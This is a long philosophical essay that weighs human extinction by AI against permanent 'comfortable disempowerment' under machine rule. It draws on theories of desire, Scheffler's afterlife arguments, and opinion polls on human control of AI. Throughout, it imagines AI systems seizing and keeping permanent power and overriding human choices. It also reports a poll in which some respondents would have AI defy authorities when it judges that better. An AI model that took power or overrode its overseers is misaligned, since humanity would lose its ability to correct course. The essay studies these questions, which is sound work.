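If wishes count after death, antifrustrationism makes no difference to which outcome is worse. Suppose each of her wishes ends up either satisfied or frustrated. Let *S* be the total strength of the satisfied wishes, *F* the total for the frustrated ones, and *T* the total for all of them. Then *S* + *F* = *T*, so the balance *S* − *F* equals *T* − 2*F*. Since *T* is the same in both outcomes, the outcome with the better balance is always the one with less frustration. A stronger wish for self-government wouldn't change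 which outcome is worse either, because extinction frustrates that wish too. But if wishes lapse at death and satisfaction is good, a stronger wish for self-government would reverse the order once its strength passed 25, the total of her other wishes.

The alarming result is in the bottom row, where death cancels wishes and satisfaction adds nothing. Painless extinction then causes the mother no loss, while machine rule causes her some every year. But almost any future in which she lives on would also score worse than extinction, because it will frustrate some wish of hers. Even a world in which people kept control of AI and cured most diseases would score below one in which everyone died in their sleep tonight.

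That counts heavily against the combination, though it does not necessarily refute antifrustrationism itself. The same reasoning implies that a contented hermit whom nobody will miss loses nothing by being killed painlessly, which very few people can believe. A defender could say that the killing is still wrong because it violates the hermit's rights, but that explains only what the killer did wrong and still implies that the hermit loses nothing.

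Antifrustrationists can avoid this result by denying that wishes lapse at death. Ajantaival writes that such views can count a premature death as bad for someone when it frustrates their preferences or ruins their life projects. An essay in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) attributes the badness of death to the suffering and frustrated preferences it involves, not to the ending of sentience itself. Those who prefer to keep the concurrence requirement can instead accept that satisfaction is good. Given the strengths of the mother's wishes, either change makes extinction the worse outcome again.

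A smaller problem remains even if wishes count after death. Dietz points out that newborns, carefree teenagers and people with broken hearts may want very little from the years ahead. Most of us think they would lose a great deal by dying, but if new satisfied wishes add nothing, they would lose little. Fehige's view partly answers this, because it counts the attitude people would have towards something if they fully represented it, even if they are unaware of that preference. By this test, a teenager who never thinks about being forty might well want to reach that age, but the test seems little help with a newborn. Counting only the wishes people hold now also leaves out everything the newborn would have come to want, and to that extent understates what the very young would lose through extinction.

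### Reasons to stay alive

Bernard Williams approached the badness of death by asking which desires give a person a reason to go on living. He called a desire conditional if the person wants the thing only if they are alive. Gorman (2016) gives the example of someone who wants to keep wearing youthful clothes if they live into their nineties. That desire gives them no reason to reach ninety. Categorical desires, such as a wish to finish a book or to see one's children grow up, don't presuppose that the person will be alive, and they help to settle whether to go on living.

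According to *Williams on immortality*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, conditional desires can be met either by achieving the aim or by extinguishing the desire, while categorical desires can be met only by achieving the aim. The wish to avoid pain is conditional, because a person can avoid pain by living without it or by being dead. People with only conditional desires would be close to indifferent between living and dying if life would go well enough to meet those desires, and would have a reason to prefer death if life was going to frustrate them.

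The wish for self-government often seems to be conditional in this way. Plenty of people would say they want a vote as long as they are around to be governed, and nobody stays alive in order to vote. If that is all the mother wants, extinction doesn't frustrate her wish, because she is no longer around to be governed, whereas comfortable disempowerment frustrates it for the rest of her life.

Her wish that her great-grandchildren not be disempowered is also conditional, but it depends on their existence rather than hers. If wishes count after death, both of these conditional wishes count against disempowerment but not against extinction.

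Some people have a categorical desire for self-government. A woman who has campaigned for twenty years for her country's first free election wants to live to see it, and extinction would frustrate that wish as surely as a machine government would. Others want a free human society to exist whether or not they are alive to see it. A historian, for example, might want there always to be republics. That wish gives the historian little reason to stay alive, since republics can survive without any one historian, but it does give the historian a reason to want humanity to survive, since there can be no republics without people.

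We can test whether a person's wish is conditional or categorical by asking whether they would mind the absence of self-governing people if there were no people at all. Someone who wouldn't mind has the conditional wish, while someone who thinks a great human achievement would have been lost has at least some of the categorical wish. Many people probably have both and have never had to work out how strong each one is. People can naturally express either wish by saying "I want people to govern themselves", so their agreement with that sentence doesn't show whether extinction would frustrate the wish behind it.

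## How strongly do people want humanity and their children to go on?

In the invented scores for the mother's wishes, humanity's continuation got a 4, compared with 9 for staying alive and 10 for her children. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler would probably think the 4 far too low. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) argues that in some respects people care more about humanity's survival than about their own, but don't notice because they take humanity's survival for granted. By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after one's own death.

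### If nobody came after us

Scheffler asks us to suppose that we will each live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He thinks most people would be deeply dismayed, even though they wouldn't live to see it, and that many of their activities would seem less worth doing. A cancer researcher who now works cheerfully, despite expecting to die before anyone finds a cure, might lose heart, since a cure may be decades away and even one found tomorrow would help people only briefly. People would also be less keen to have children who would die within a month of them.

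The asteroid kills everyone you love who outlives you, which would be horrifying even if the rest of humanity survived. To set that loss aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which the last recorded birth was more than twenty-five years ago. Everyone can live to old age, but nobody will come after them. James's characters sink into apathy, suicides rise, and the government opens pornography shops because people are losing interest in sex. Scheffler doesn't insist on these details, and his "afterlife conjecture" is only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He allows that people would still want relief from severe pain and that friendship would probably still matter to them.

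Scheffler then points out that everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon, yet world leaders hold no crisis meetings about it. The infertile world differs only in that no new people arrive, and that would be a catastrophe. He concludes that, in this respect, the arrival of strangers who don't exist yet matters more to us than our own survival or that of the people we love. He considers two simpler explanations. People might be upset because they grew up expecting humanity to last, but he doubts that people raised as the last generation would have any more confidence in the value of what they did. Or they might dread growing old with nobody to look after them, but he thinks they would still see a catastrophe even if robots could care for them.

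Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, argues that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose a traveller sets out across a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Losing the apples does little harm while the oranges last, but then losing the oranges is fatal. This doesn't make oranges worth more than apples, because the same would be true if the oranges were lost first. Likewise, the people in James's novel lose future generations when they are already going to die themselves, and they may be unable to bear the combination. A proper comparison would include a world where the people now alive live on indefinitely and nobody new is born. Hiller suspects that many people would choose that world over one in which they die at the usual age and new generations follow.

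Scheffler offers one direct choice. You can die sooner, with humanity surviving long after you, or live longer while everyone else dies at once. He would not hesitate to choose the earlier death. Many people would probably choose it too, but the longer life would also be one without family, friends or any other company, so rejecting it is weak evidence of how much they want humanity itself to continue.

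The comparison with disempowerment depends more on how bad the two losses are together than on which is larger, because extinction by AI causes both and comfortable disempowerment causes neither, at least at first. The fruit example suggests some caution about adding separate scores, as was done with the invented numbers. Part of the mother's wish for humanity to continue may be a wish for her children and grandchildren to have people to live among, and adding 4 to 10 would count that part twice.

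Mark Johnston, reviewing Scheffler's lectures in Boston Review, objects that something can be necessary for other things to matter without mattering more than they do. Nothing would matter to us without the Big Bang, but we don't care about the Big Bang more than about our families. Scheffler had considered a similar objection about oxygen, and answered that humanity's survival, unlike oxygen, also matters to people in its own right. That seems correct, but it means that the strength of people's wish for humanity to survive depends on how much its survival matters to them in its own right, and the gloom they would feel in an infertile world doesn't measure that.

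### Why people might want it

Scheffler (2018), in *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, gives four kinds of reason for caring whether humanity continues:

- **Interest:** the value of many of our activities depends on there being people later.
- **Love:** many people are attached to humanity itself, and its destruction would distress them as the death of a loved person would.
- **Valuation:** other things that people treasure, such as singing, friendship and jokes, would disappear along with humanity.
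- **Reciprocity:** future people depend on us for their existence, and we depend on them for some of the value of our own lives.

Love and valuation are close to being wishes themselves. Interest and reciprocity are harder to count as additional wishes, because a researcher who is glad to help future patients presumably already cares whether they get well. Hiller cites the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who thinks Scheffler's arguments, at their best, depart less from classical utilitarianism than Scheffler supposes. If people want future generations to exist mainly because those generations would have good lives, the four kinds of reason largely support a single wish, and it would be a mistake to score it four times.

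The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt, who also commented on the lectures, thought Scheffler had mostly found self-regarding reasons for wanting humanity to continue. As Johnston explains their point, news that humanity was about to end would undermine our confidence in what we value, so each of us has a selfish reason to hope it isn't. Johnston adds that this reason might reach only a few generations ahead, so someone who wanted only to avoid that collapse of confidence could be content for humanity to die out in 2300. Scheffler agrees that people don't need humanity to be immortal, but he thinks they need it to last for a long and indefinite time after their own deaths. He suspects that nobody really knows how to think about billions of years.

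### Dismay at foreseeing the end

People can lose heart over the end only if they know it is coming. If AI kills everyone without warning, nobody lives through anything like James's novel. But Scheffler distinguishes people's distress about the end from the end itself, and points out that the end wouldn't distress them if it didn't already matter to them. On the standard desire theory, the end frustrates people's desires whether or not they foresee it.

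Distress at humanity's end can also fade while the desire for humanity to continue remains. Wolf, in a reply described by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, expects that the news would be disorienting at first, but sees no good reason why people shouldn't in due course "snap out of it". They would still have time to make beautiful things and help one another. Wolf may well be right, but it wouldn't follow that people had stopped wanting humanity to continue. Bereaved parents still want their child to be alive after they go back to work.

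Dismay is therefore only indirect evidence of a wish, and it could reflect several different wishes. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, suggests that people upset by the thought of extinction may be sympathising with the last generation, who would watch their projects fail and the people they love die. Someone moved only by that suffering wants people to be spared a terrible end, and a painless end that nobody saw coming would frustrate this wish much less. Cholbi adds that the last generation might miss good years they would otherwise have had. Even a sudden, painless extinction would take those years from everyone.

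In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman imagines astronomers predicting that intelligent beings with lives as good as ours will soon appear on a distant planet and thrive for hundreds of millions of years. A black hole then destroys the planet just before they emerge. Timmerman thinks some sorrow is the right response, even though no existing person is worse off, simply because the universe will contain much less good than we had reason to expect. Some of the dismay at human extinction may be like this. It would be sincere, but many people who felt it would probably rank the wish behind it far below their wishes for their own families.

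Timmerman also doubts that most people's projects depend on posterity as much as a cancer researcher's do. Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition, and no one will photograph it. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will enjoy the sculpture as much as she had expected, so it seems odd for her to think it less worth making. Most teachers, nurses and cooks likewise serve people who are already alive. They may want humanity to continue, but their work would keep most of its point if it didn't.

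The loss of heart that Scheffler describes may be a bigger problem under disempowerment than under sudden extinction, because people would live through disempowerment. The cancer researcher would still have future patients to think of, but machines might cure them without her, and she could spend forty years feeling that her life was pointless. But not all of this would count against machine rule, since equally capable machines under human control could also do her job better than she can.

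### Surveys and behaviour

The most direct evidence is in *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2024), which reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants considered preventing extinction a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources than it gets, but they saw it as only one of several important issues. According to a later version of the paper, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, the American participants' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and their median answer for how high it would have to be for prevention to become the very highest priority was about 30%. Giving people reasons to change their minds had little effect, so they don't seem likely to drop these opinions after hearing an argument or two.

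We can try to estimate how bad the participants think extinction is by assuming that they rank problems by expected loss, meaning the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Let *L* be the loss from extinction and *T* the expected loss from the problem a person now ranks highest. If extinction would rank equally high if its probability were 30%, then 0.3*L* = *T*, so *L* is about 3.3 times *T*. At a probability of 5%, the expected loss from extinction is 0.05*L*, or one sixth of *T*.

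If the top problem is poverty or crime, it is hard to believe that anyone thinks the death of every human being is only about three times as bad. More likely, people don't set priorities by multiplying how bad an outcome is by how likely it is. They may also consider whether governments can do anything about a problem, or feel that people who are suffering now have a stronger claim to help. A mother could want her children to live more than anything else and still prefer that public money go to hospitals. So the 30% figure probably reflects people's views on public policy more than how much they want humanity to survive.

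In a separate experiment reported in *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues tested whether people want humanity to last for its own sake or only want there to be many happy lives. Participants compared a long future with a small population, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, with a short future with a large one, such as a billion at a time for 300 years. Both examples total 300 billion person-years, and the experimenters also held happiness equal. People preferred the long future. They seem to want humanity to last as well as wanting people to have good lives. Sympathy with the last generation alone is hard to accept as an explanation, since both futures have one. The experiment doesn't show how strong this extra preference is, because nobody had to give anything up for it.

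Coleman and colleagues also cite experiments by Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), with 2,507 participants, as evidence that most people don't want humanity to go extinct relatively soon. The quality of the future also mattered to participants, who saw extinction as uniquely bad, beyond the deaths it involves, when it meant losing a utopian future. There is still little research on the subject. ORI plans nationally representative surveys of people's beliefs and feelings about human extinction as part of *The End of the World*, a project that began in May 2025.

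People's behaviour suggests a weaker concern for later generations. Hiller notes that people keep emitting greenhouse gases although later generations will suffer for it, and that economists and psychologists generally find that people heavily discount benefits to future generations. But emissions are a poor test of how much someone cares, because one person who stops flying makes almost no difference to the climate. Hiller also describes research on "generativity", a concern for later generations that the psychologist Erik Erikson thought people tend to develop as they grow older. The wish for humanity to continue is therefore probably very common but, for most people, considerably weaker than their wishes about their own lives and families.

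### People who would welcome the end

Some people expect the end of the world to be a good thing. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* describes a scale by Billet and co-authors that measures beliefs about the end of the world, such as whether it will ultimately be good or bad. The main survey covered 1,409 American adults, including Catholics, Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

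Such answers don't necessarily count against the wish for humanity to survive. A Christian who looks forward to Christ's return wants God to end history, but may be as horrified as anyone by the thought of machines killing her children. She may also think the end will be good without wanting it in her lifetime. Still, religious belief probably weakens some people's wish for humanity to continue on Earth. Scheffler, who writes mainly about people who don't expect to survive their own deaths, worries that those who do may accept the disappearance of life on Earth too easily.

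Others want humanity to end voluntarily. Some of them are anti-natalists, who think it is wrong to create new people, and the infertile world would give them roughly what they want. Extinction by AI would also give them a future without people, but by killing everyone, which hardly any of them want. Comfortable disempowerment would frustrate their wish if people kept having children. So an anti-natalist might find extinction less bad than most people do, but would still lose their own life and the people they love.

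Some people would be happy for AI systems to succeed humanity. In a footnote, Scheffler asks how we would feel if a new species of nonhuman persons appeared on Earth just as human beings died out. He thinks this might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but doubts that it would seem as good as our own survival. Enthusiasts for AI successors presumably disagree. Either extinction or disempowerment could give them what they want, as long as the machines were the kind of beings they hoped for and not, for example, ones that only made paperclips. But most of these enthusiasts probably also want their children or friends to live, and comfortable disempowerment would allow that as well as AI successors.

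### What would count as humanity going on

Comfortable disempowerment may well satisfy someone who only wants human beings to exist in the year 2300. A preference for a long future with few people over a short one with many is especially easy to satisfy this way. Machines that kept a million contented people in a reserve for 300,000 years would satisfy it better than a crowded, self-governing civilisation that lasted 300 years. But presumably few people who prefer the long future had a reserve in mind. When people say they want humanity to continue, they are usually assuming something about how those future people will live.

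In his 2018 book, Scheffler claims that people want the chain of generations to continue "under conditions conducive to human flourishing". According to a discussion of his view in the New Statesman (2020), the value of literature, sport, religion, education and conservation also depends partly on people flourishing long after we are dead. Johnston describes futures that wouldn't meet this condition, including one in which human beings are docile food for aliens and one in which everybody does nothing but take part in reality shows. Such a future demoralises Johnston as much as no future at all, and in some moods more. For anyone who feels the same way, disempowerment that degraded human life enough could frustrate the wish for humanity to continue as much as extinction would.

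Whether comfortable machine rule is that bad depends on what flourishing requires. Johnston's list of joys includes eating, conversation, music, games and raising children, all of which people could have without controlling anything. Scheffler puts more weight on traditions, which let people pass on what they value to others who will look after it. Many traditions could survive under machine rule. A cellist can reasonably hope that people will still play Bach, and a rabbi can hope that they will still study the Torah. Someone who has spent her life defending her country's constitution has much less to hope for, because no one will govern by it, even if the ceremonies continue.

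Machines might also change what people value, but that alone wouldn't frustrate the wish Scheffler describes. He expects later generations to have values we can't predict, including some we wouldn't welcome, and thinks we want human beings to survive anyway. People may still care what causes the change. Many parents accept that their grandchildren will have strange opinions, but would mind if a machine had chosen those opinions to keep the grandchildren quiet.

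A parent's wishes can be divided up in much the same way, as the table shows.

| The wish | Extinction | Comfortable disempowerment | Harsh disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are people in 2300 | Frustrated | Satisfied if the machines keep people alive | Unclear |
| People in 2300 flourish | Frustrated | Depends on whether flourishing requires self-rule | Frustrated |
| My children live | Frustrated | Satisfied | Unclear |
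| My children thrive | Frustrated | Depends on whether thriving requires being needed | Frustrated |
| My children choose for themselves | Frustrated, unless the wish applies only while they are alive | Satisfied in private life, frustrated in politics | Mostly frustrated |

Scheffler calls the loss of a child one of the most devastating things that can happen to a person, and few parents would disagree. The wish that one's children live is also the easiest of these wishes to satisfy under comfortable disempowerment. Because it covers only the next eighty years or so, it could be fully satisfied even if the machines later let humanity die out. People who don't have children yet may have a lot at stake too. Timmerman points out that would-be parents often choose their jobs, homes and partners with children in mind. Extinction would make those preparations useless, but under comfortable disempowerment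 they could probably still have the family they planned for.

Wanting a child to thrive usually includes wanting the child to be alive, so extinction frustrates the whole wish. Rule by AI may frustrate only part of it, and the size of that part depends on how much the parent wants the child to be needed.

Of the things people want for their children, the freedom to choose for themselves is the one AI rule threatens most. Many parents care mainly about their children's private choices, which could survive comfortable disempowerment. Others also want their children to have a say in how their society is run. That is a wish for self-government on a child's behalf, and polls about keeping AI under human control probably measure its strength better than surveys about extinction do.

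## How strongly do people want human beings to govern themselves?

People who say they want self-government may mean at least four things. They may want to run their own lives, to have a say in their country's government, to keep outsiders from ruling their people, or to have humanity as a whole decide its own future. People can have some of these without the others. In the 1970s, most Hong Kong residents ran their own lives with fairly little interference, but London appointed their governor. Ghanaians gained independence from foreign rule in 1957, but lost most of their say in government when the country became a one-party state in 1964.

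| The wish | In a democracy today | In a dictatorship today | Comfortable disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| To run my own life | Mostly satisfied | Varies widely | Mostly satisfied if machines leave private life alone |
| To have a say in my country | Partly satisfied | Frustrated | Frustrated, except perhaps in local matters |
| That outsiders don't rule my people | Usually satisfied | Usually satisfied | Frustrated if machines count as outsiders |
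| That humanity decides its own future | Partly satisfied | Partly satisfied | Frustrated |

Life in British Hong Kong was a little like comfortable disempowerment, and many people moved there from mainland China. They may have cared more about safety, wages and private freedom than about who governed them. But they were leaving a dictatorship, so they weren't giving up self-rule to get these things.

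Machine rulers might also interfere in private life. In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) imagines AI that acts in people's best interests and knows better than they do what to eat, whom to date and how to vote. People who insisted on deciding for themselves would get worse results, so most would stop, and would gradually lose the ability to decide. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't make them well. But a guardian, unlike an adviser, can overrule the person. A woman who takes an AI's advice about dinner every night still runs her own life if she can ignore the advice when she likes.

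Krook also holds that no reward can make up for lost autonomy, and discusses the slaveholders who defended slavery by saying that the people they enslaved were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. This answers the slaveholders well, but it makes slavery a poor model for a future in which people really are content and can live where and with whom they choose. On a preference account, whether anything can make up for lost autonomy depends on what each person wants.

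It is also unclear whether machines count as outsiders. An AI system trained on a people's own books and conversations might seem less foreign to them than a colonial governor did. But American and Chinese companies build most of the strongest systems, so a Kenyan or a Peruvian could reasonably see machine rule as foreign rule.

### Wanting self-rule for its own sake

Some people may want self-government only because it protects them from bad government. If so, machines that reliably governed well would not frustrate anything these people ultimately care about.

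Philosophers who write about colonialism and territory have given reasons for wanting more than good government. Anna Stilz, in *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), argues that people have an interest in living under institutions that reflect their shared priorities, so that they can see those institutions as their own work. A colonial power wouldn't satisfy that interest just by running honest courts and good hospitals, even if it governed better than any local government would. Margaret Moore, in *A Political Theory of Territory* (2015), puts more weight on the relationships between members of a political community and on the value of controlling the conditions of their common life.

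Similarly, most couples would want to choose their baby's name themselves, even if a committee of experts might choose one that led to less teasing at school.

Stilz's argument might allow a people to choose machine rule, as long as they shared the machines' priorities and could end the arrangement. If disempowerment is permanent, they can't end it. People who changed their minds would have to live with it, and so would their grandchildren, who never agreed to it.

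Moore's argument fits countries better than it fits humanity. Moore holds that a group has a claim to govern itself when its members share a political identity, can run institutions and have a history of political cooperation, and humanity barely meets these conditions. Many people who dislike the thought of machines ruling the world may mostly be thinking of their own country. If so, it would be a mistake to give full weight to both their wish for national self-government and a wish that humanity govern itself. But some people probably do have a separate wish for humanity to govern itself, and would mind human beings coming second to machines even if they had never cared much about politics.

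Stilz and Moore argue about what people are entitled to, and don't measure how many people care about it.

### Polls on human control of AI

About eight in ten American adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the US government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans agreed. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026 (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

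The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, surveyed 1,202 people, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığın varlığını tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor* (2026). Of these, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Thirty percent said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said the companies should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from 18 September, also reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow development but not stop it.

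All this is at least as much about safety as about self-government. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI might kill her has good reason to want people to control it, even if she has never cared who governs. To learn whether comfortable disempowerment would frustrate her, researchers would have to ask whether she would still want human control if she were sure the machines would treat her well.

Human control of AI could also mean control by a few people whom everyone else distrusts. If an AI company's chief executive used obedient machines to take over the world, AI would still be under human control, but hardly anyone who asks for human control means this. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. More people worried about human beings using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%).

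The poll wording closest to a wish for self-government comes from a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute. FLI's *AI Principles* (2026) reports an online poll of 1,004 likely voters on 19–20 February 2026. In it, 67% agreed strongly and 16% somewhat that humanity must remain in control of AI and that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to it. Respondents also chose between two longer statements. 77% chose the statement that AI must stay under human control, and 11% chose the statement that AI should run with more independence "because speed and scale matter". But the first statement also mentioned an off-switch and honest builders, which almost anyone would like, and voters might have split more evenly if the second had offered them something they wanted, such as cures for their illnesses.

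An earlier Quinnipiac University poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came closer to separating trust in AI from a wish for human involvement. On 19–23 March, interviewers asked 1,397 adults to suppose that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% only the human. Some respondents may want a human involved whatever the results, but it is also reasonable to think that two readers will catch more than one, even if one is less accurate. In the same survey, 80% were unwilling to have a job with an AI program as their direct supervisor.

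A CBS News (2026) survey of 2,500 adults, also from March, suggests that much of the resistance is general distrust of AI. People who didn't want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to say that the military shouldn't use it for analysis. That distrust would presumably fade if AI proved reliable, but a wish for self-rule for its own sake might not.

Respondents could tell pollsters that human control is very important without giving anything up. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting American workers was about as popular, while only about half of adults thought it highly important to promote innovation, and slightly fewer to compete with China. So we know roughly which aims people put first, but not by how much. Quinnipiac did include a trade-off when it asked about making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed AI development, and 86% were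 in favour. In the same poll, 81% thought safety more important than staying at the forefront of innovation, according to International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026). But both questions are about safety rather than human control, and most respondents wouldn't notice slower progress.

People can give alarming answers about AI and still have little interest in the subject. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues. It would be unfair to count this only against the wish for self-government, since the same people presumably want very much to survive. But it does mean that we can't tell from the polls how strongly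 people want self-government, and the mother's invented score of 5 for it could just as well be 2 or 20.

### Letting machines or strong leaders decide

In Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, 41% of likely American voters aged 18 to 39 said they would support a proposal to take power away from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI system control the majority of public policy decisions. The Heartland Institute, a free-market advocacy group, sponsored the poll. Commentators in The Washington Times (2025) warned against concluding that most young people trust AI, since a majority had opposed handing such decisions to it.

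Europeans gave similar answers before chatbots were common. According to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019), a quarter of Europeans in one survey said they would prefer AI to politicians for policy decisions. In a later study by IE University in Spain, more than half of respondents supported replacing some lawmakers with AI. NBC Washington reports that Oscar Jonsson, one of the study's main researchers, linked the result to political polarisation and a long decline in belief in democracy.

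Jonsson's explanation suggests that many of these people are tired of politicians and would not necessarily welcome rule by machines. The same problem affects a question in the Global Dialogues, an international survey series by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). In the ninth round, with 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. CIP's *Democracy and AI* gives a figure of 58% when AI is compared with local representatives, but the *2025 Global Dialogues Index* gives 58% as the share who trust chatbots more than their representatives, so the higher figure may be about trust.

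Thinking that AI would decide better is different from wanting it to decide. A man may admit that his sister would manage his money better and still want to manage it himself. Participants in the ninth round preferred AI help to human help in understanding issues and making their own choices. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* similarly reports that people surveyed in Britain and Japan are open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but deeply resistant to giving it democratic decisions. The answer closest to accepting disempowerment is in CIP's review, where 28% thought that AI should go against existing rules or the authorities when it works out that doing so would lead to a better result.

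Many people are also willing to give unelected human beings more power. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey of 24 countries, a median of 26% thought it would be good to have a strong leader who could decide without interference from parliament or the courts. The median was 58% for rule by experts instead of elected officials and 77% for representative democracy, so many people in a typical country must have approved of both. They probably want competent government and haven't decided who should have the last word.

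Everyday use of AI is weak evidence that people would let it govern them, because they can reject a chatbot's holiday plan but a prisoner can't reject a parole decision. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports an online survey of 5,154 American adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026, which used quotas and weighting, not a random sample. It found that 72% had used a major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. More would let it assist, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

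Some of these attitudes change quickly. The Rutgers researchers found that the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% in late 2024 to 44% in August 2026, while the Republican share rose from 45% to 56%. Such large swings probably depend partly on who is in office. Support for oversight seems more consistent across parties, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans favouring strict regulation.

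The biggest difference between disempowerment and the proposals in these surveys is that disempowerment would be permanent. A voter who would let AI set policy probably imagines that people could switch it off if it did badly, much as they can vote out a government. Such a voter could support the experiment and still strongly want human beings to keep the power to end it.

### Are most people powerless already?

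Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the AP interviewed about its poll, expects AI to keep evolving and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Most people could say the same about interest rates, wars and their country's energy supply. They have one vote among millions, and many have never met anyone who makes national policy. So it might seem that most people would lose almost nothing if machines replaced the distant officials who now decide these things.

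This is a good argument against anyone who wants only personal influence, since a person with a one-in-eight-billion share of humanity's power has little to lose. But, as with the juror, people may care about belonging to the group that decides, and that group can have great power even if each member has very little. No single person could have saved the ozone layer, but after scientists found the damage and the public became worried, governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals causing it. Even someone who did nothing about it belonged to a species that could notice and correct a mistake.

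If almost everyone in a democracy came to hate a policy, they could eventually change it, although it might take decades. Under permanent disempowerment, even unanimous opposition would change nothing unless the change happened to fit the AIs' goals. A wish that one's people be able to change course is therefore frustrated as soon as they lose that ability, even if they would never have used it.

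The reply is weaker for members of a minority that always loses. If their neighbours have outvoted them on language, schools and land for a century, they may take no comfort in the majority's ability to change course. They might prefer being governed by a fair-minded machine to being governed by a hostile majority, and it's hard to see why someone who holds a preference account should call them wrong.

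People who live under dictatorships are a much larger group. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre, estimates that about 72% of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2024, though this includes India, which holds contested elections. People in autocracies have little or no say in their government, but their people could gain one. Dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, who sometimes stop obeying. In Leipzig in October 1989, the East German security forces let tens of thousands of protesters march, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. An AI government might have police that never refuse an order and rulers that never grow old and die.

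Permanent disempowerment would take away the chance of future self-government from people who don't govern themselves now. Counting only frustration, a person's expected loss compared with the present course of events is the strength of their wish for self-government multiplied by the probability that they would otherwise have it. If the strength is 5, a citizen of a stable democracy with a probability of 0.9 loses 4.5, while someone under a secure dictatorship with a probability of 0.2 loses 1. If wishes still count after death, a wish for one's great-grandchildren to be free may considerably raise the loss for the person under dictatorship, since few dictatorships last for a century.

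A low *p* makes disempowerment less of a change for the worse, but it doesn't narrow the gap between disempowerment and extinction, because the baseline cancels out when the two are compared. The argument from powerlessness matters to the ranking only if it shows that people don't want self-government very much. Billions of people live without it, but many of them have no safe way to ask for it, so their silence is weak evidence of indifference.

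Comfortable rule by AI might satisfy some wishes of people under repressive governments better than those governments do. A North Korean woman could choose her job, read what she liked and travel abroad. But she would lose the hope that North Koreans might one day govern themselves, and would have to weigh that loss against freedoms she has never had.

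## What do people choose when survival and self-rule conflict?

During the Cold War, pollsters asked people to choose between living under communism and dying in a nuclear war. In 1961, when the Soviet Union was pressing the Western allies to leave Berlin and many people feared the dispute would lead to nuclear war, Britain's Gallup poll asked, "Would you rather be Red than dead?" According to Time, 31% chose communism, 21% chose nuclear war, and 48% refused to answer.

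Three in five of those who answered preferred communist rule, but so many people refused to choose that the majority of all respondents could have favored either option. Time magazine called the question "loaded". Some people may also have rejected the choice because they thought it could be avoided, since 81% had faith in a summit meeting.

Americans seem to have been more willing to fight, though it is hard to say by how much. *Better Dead Than Red*, an online exhibition about civil defence, reports that 82% of Americans polled during the same crisis preferred nuclear war to communism, but it doesn't name the pollster or quote the question.

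Better-documented American polls asked about the risk of war. UConn Today's *When the Wall Came Tumbling Down* reports that 57% told Gallup in August 1961 that the allies should fight their way into Berlin if necessary. Goldberg's student thesis on American opinion during the crisis gives 64% for that month. It also cites a July poll in which 85% wanted to keep American troops in West Berlin even at the risk of war, and 6% wanted to pull them out.

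Accepting a risk of war is different from choosing war. Several of the newspaper readers Goldberg quotes thought that showing readiness to fight was the best way to avoid fighting. One reader in Miami saw no real choice, because he expected Americans who surrendered to die in slave camps. Someone who believes that will prefer war to communism, but we can't infer from that preference whether they would rather die than live comfortably without power.

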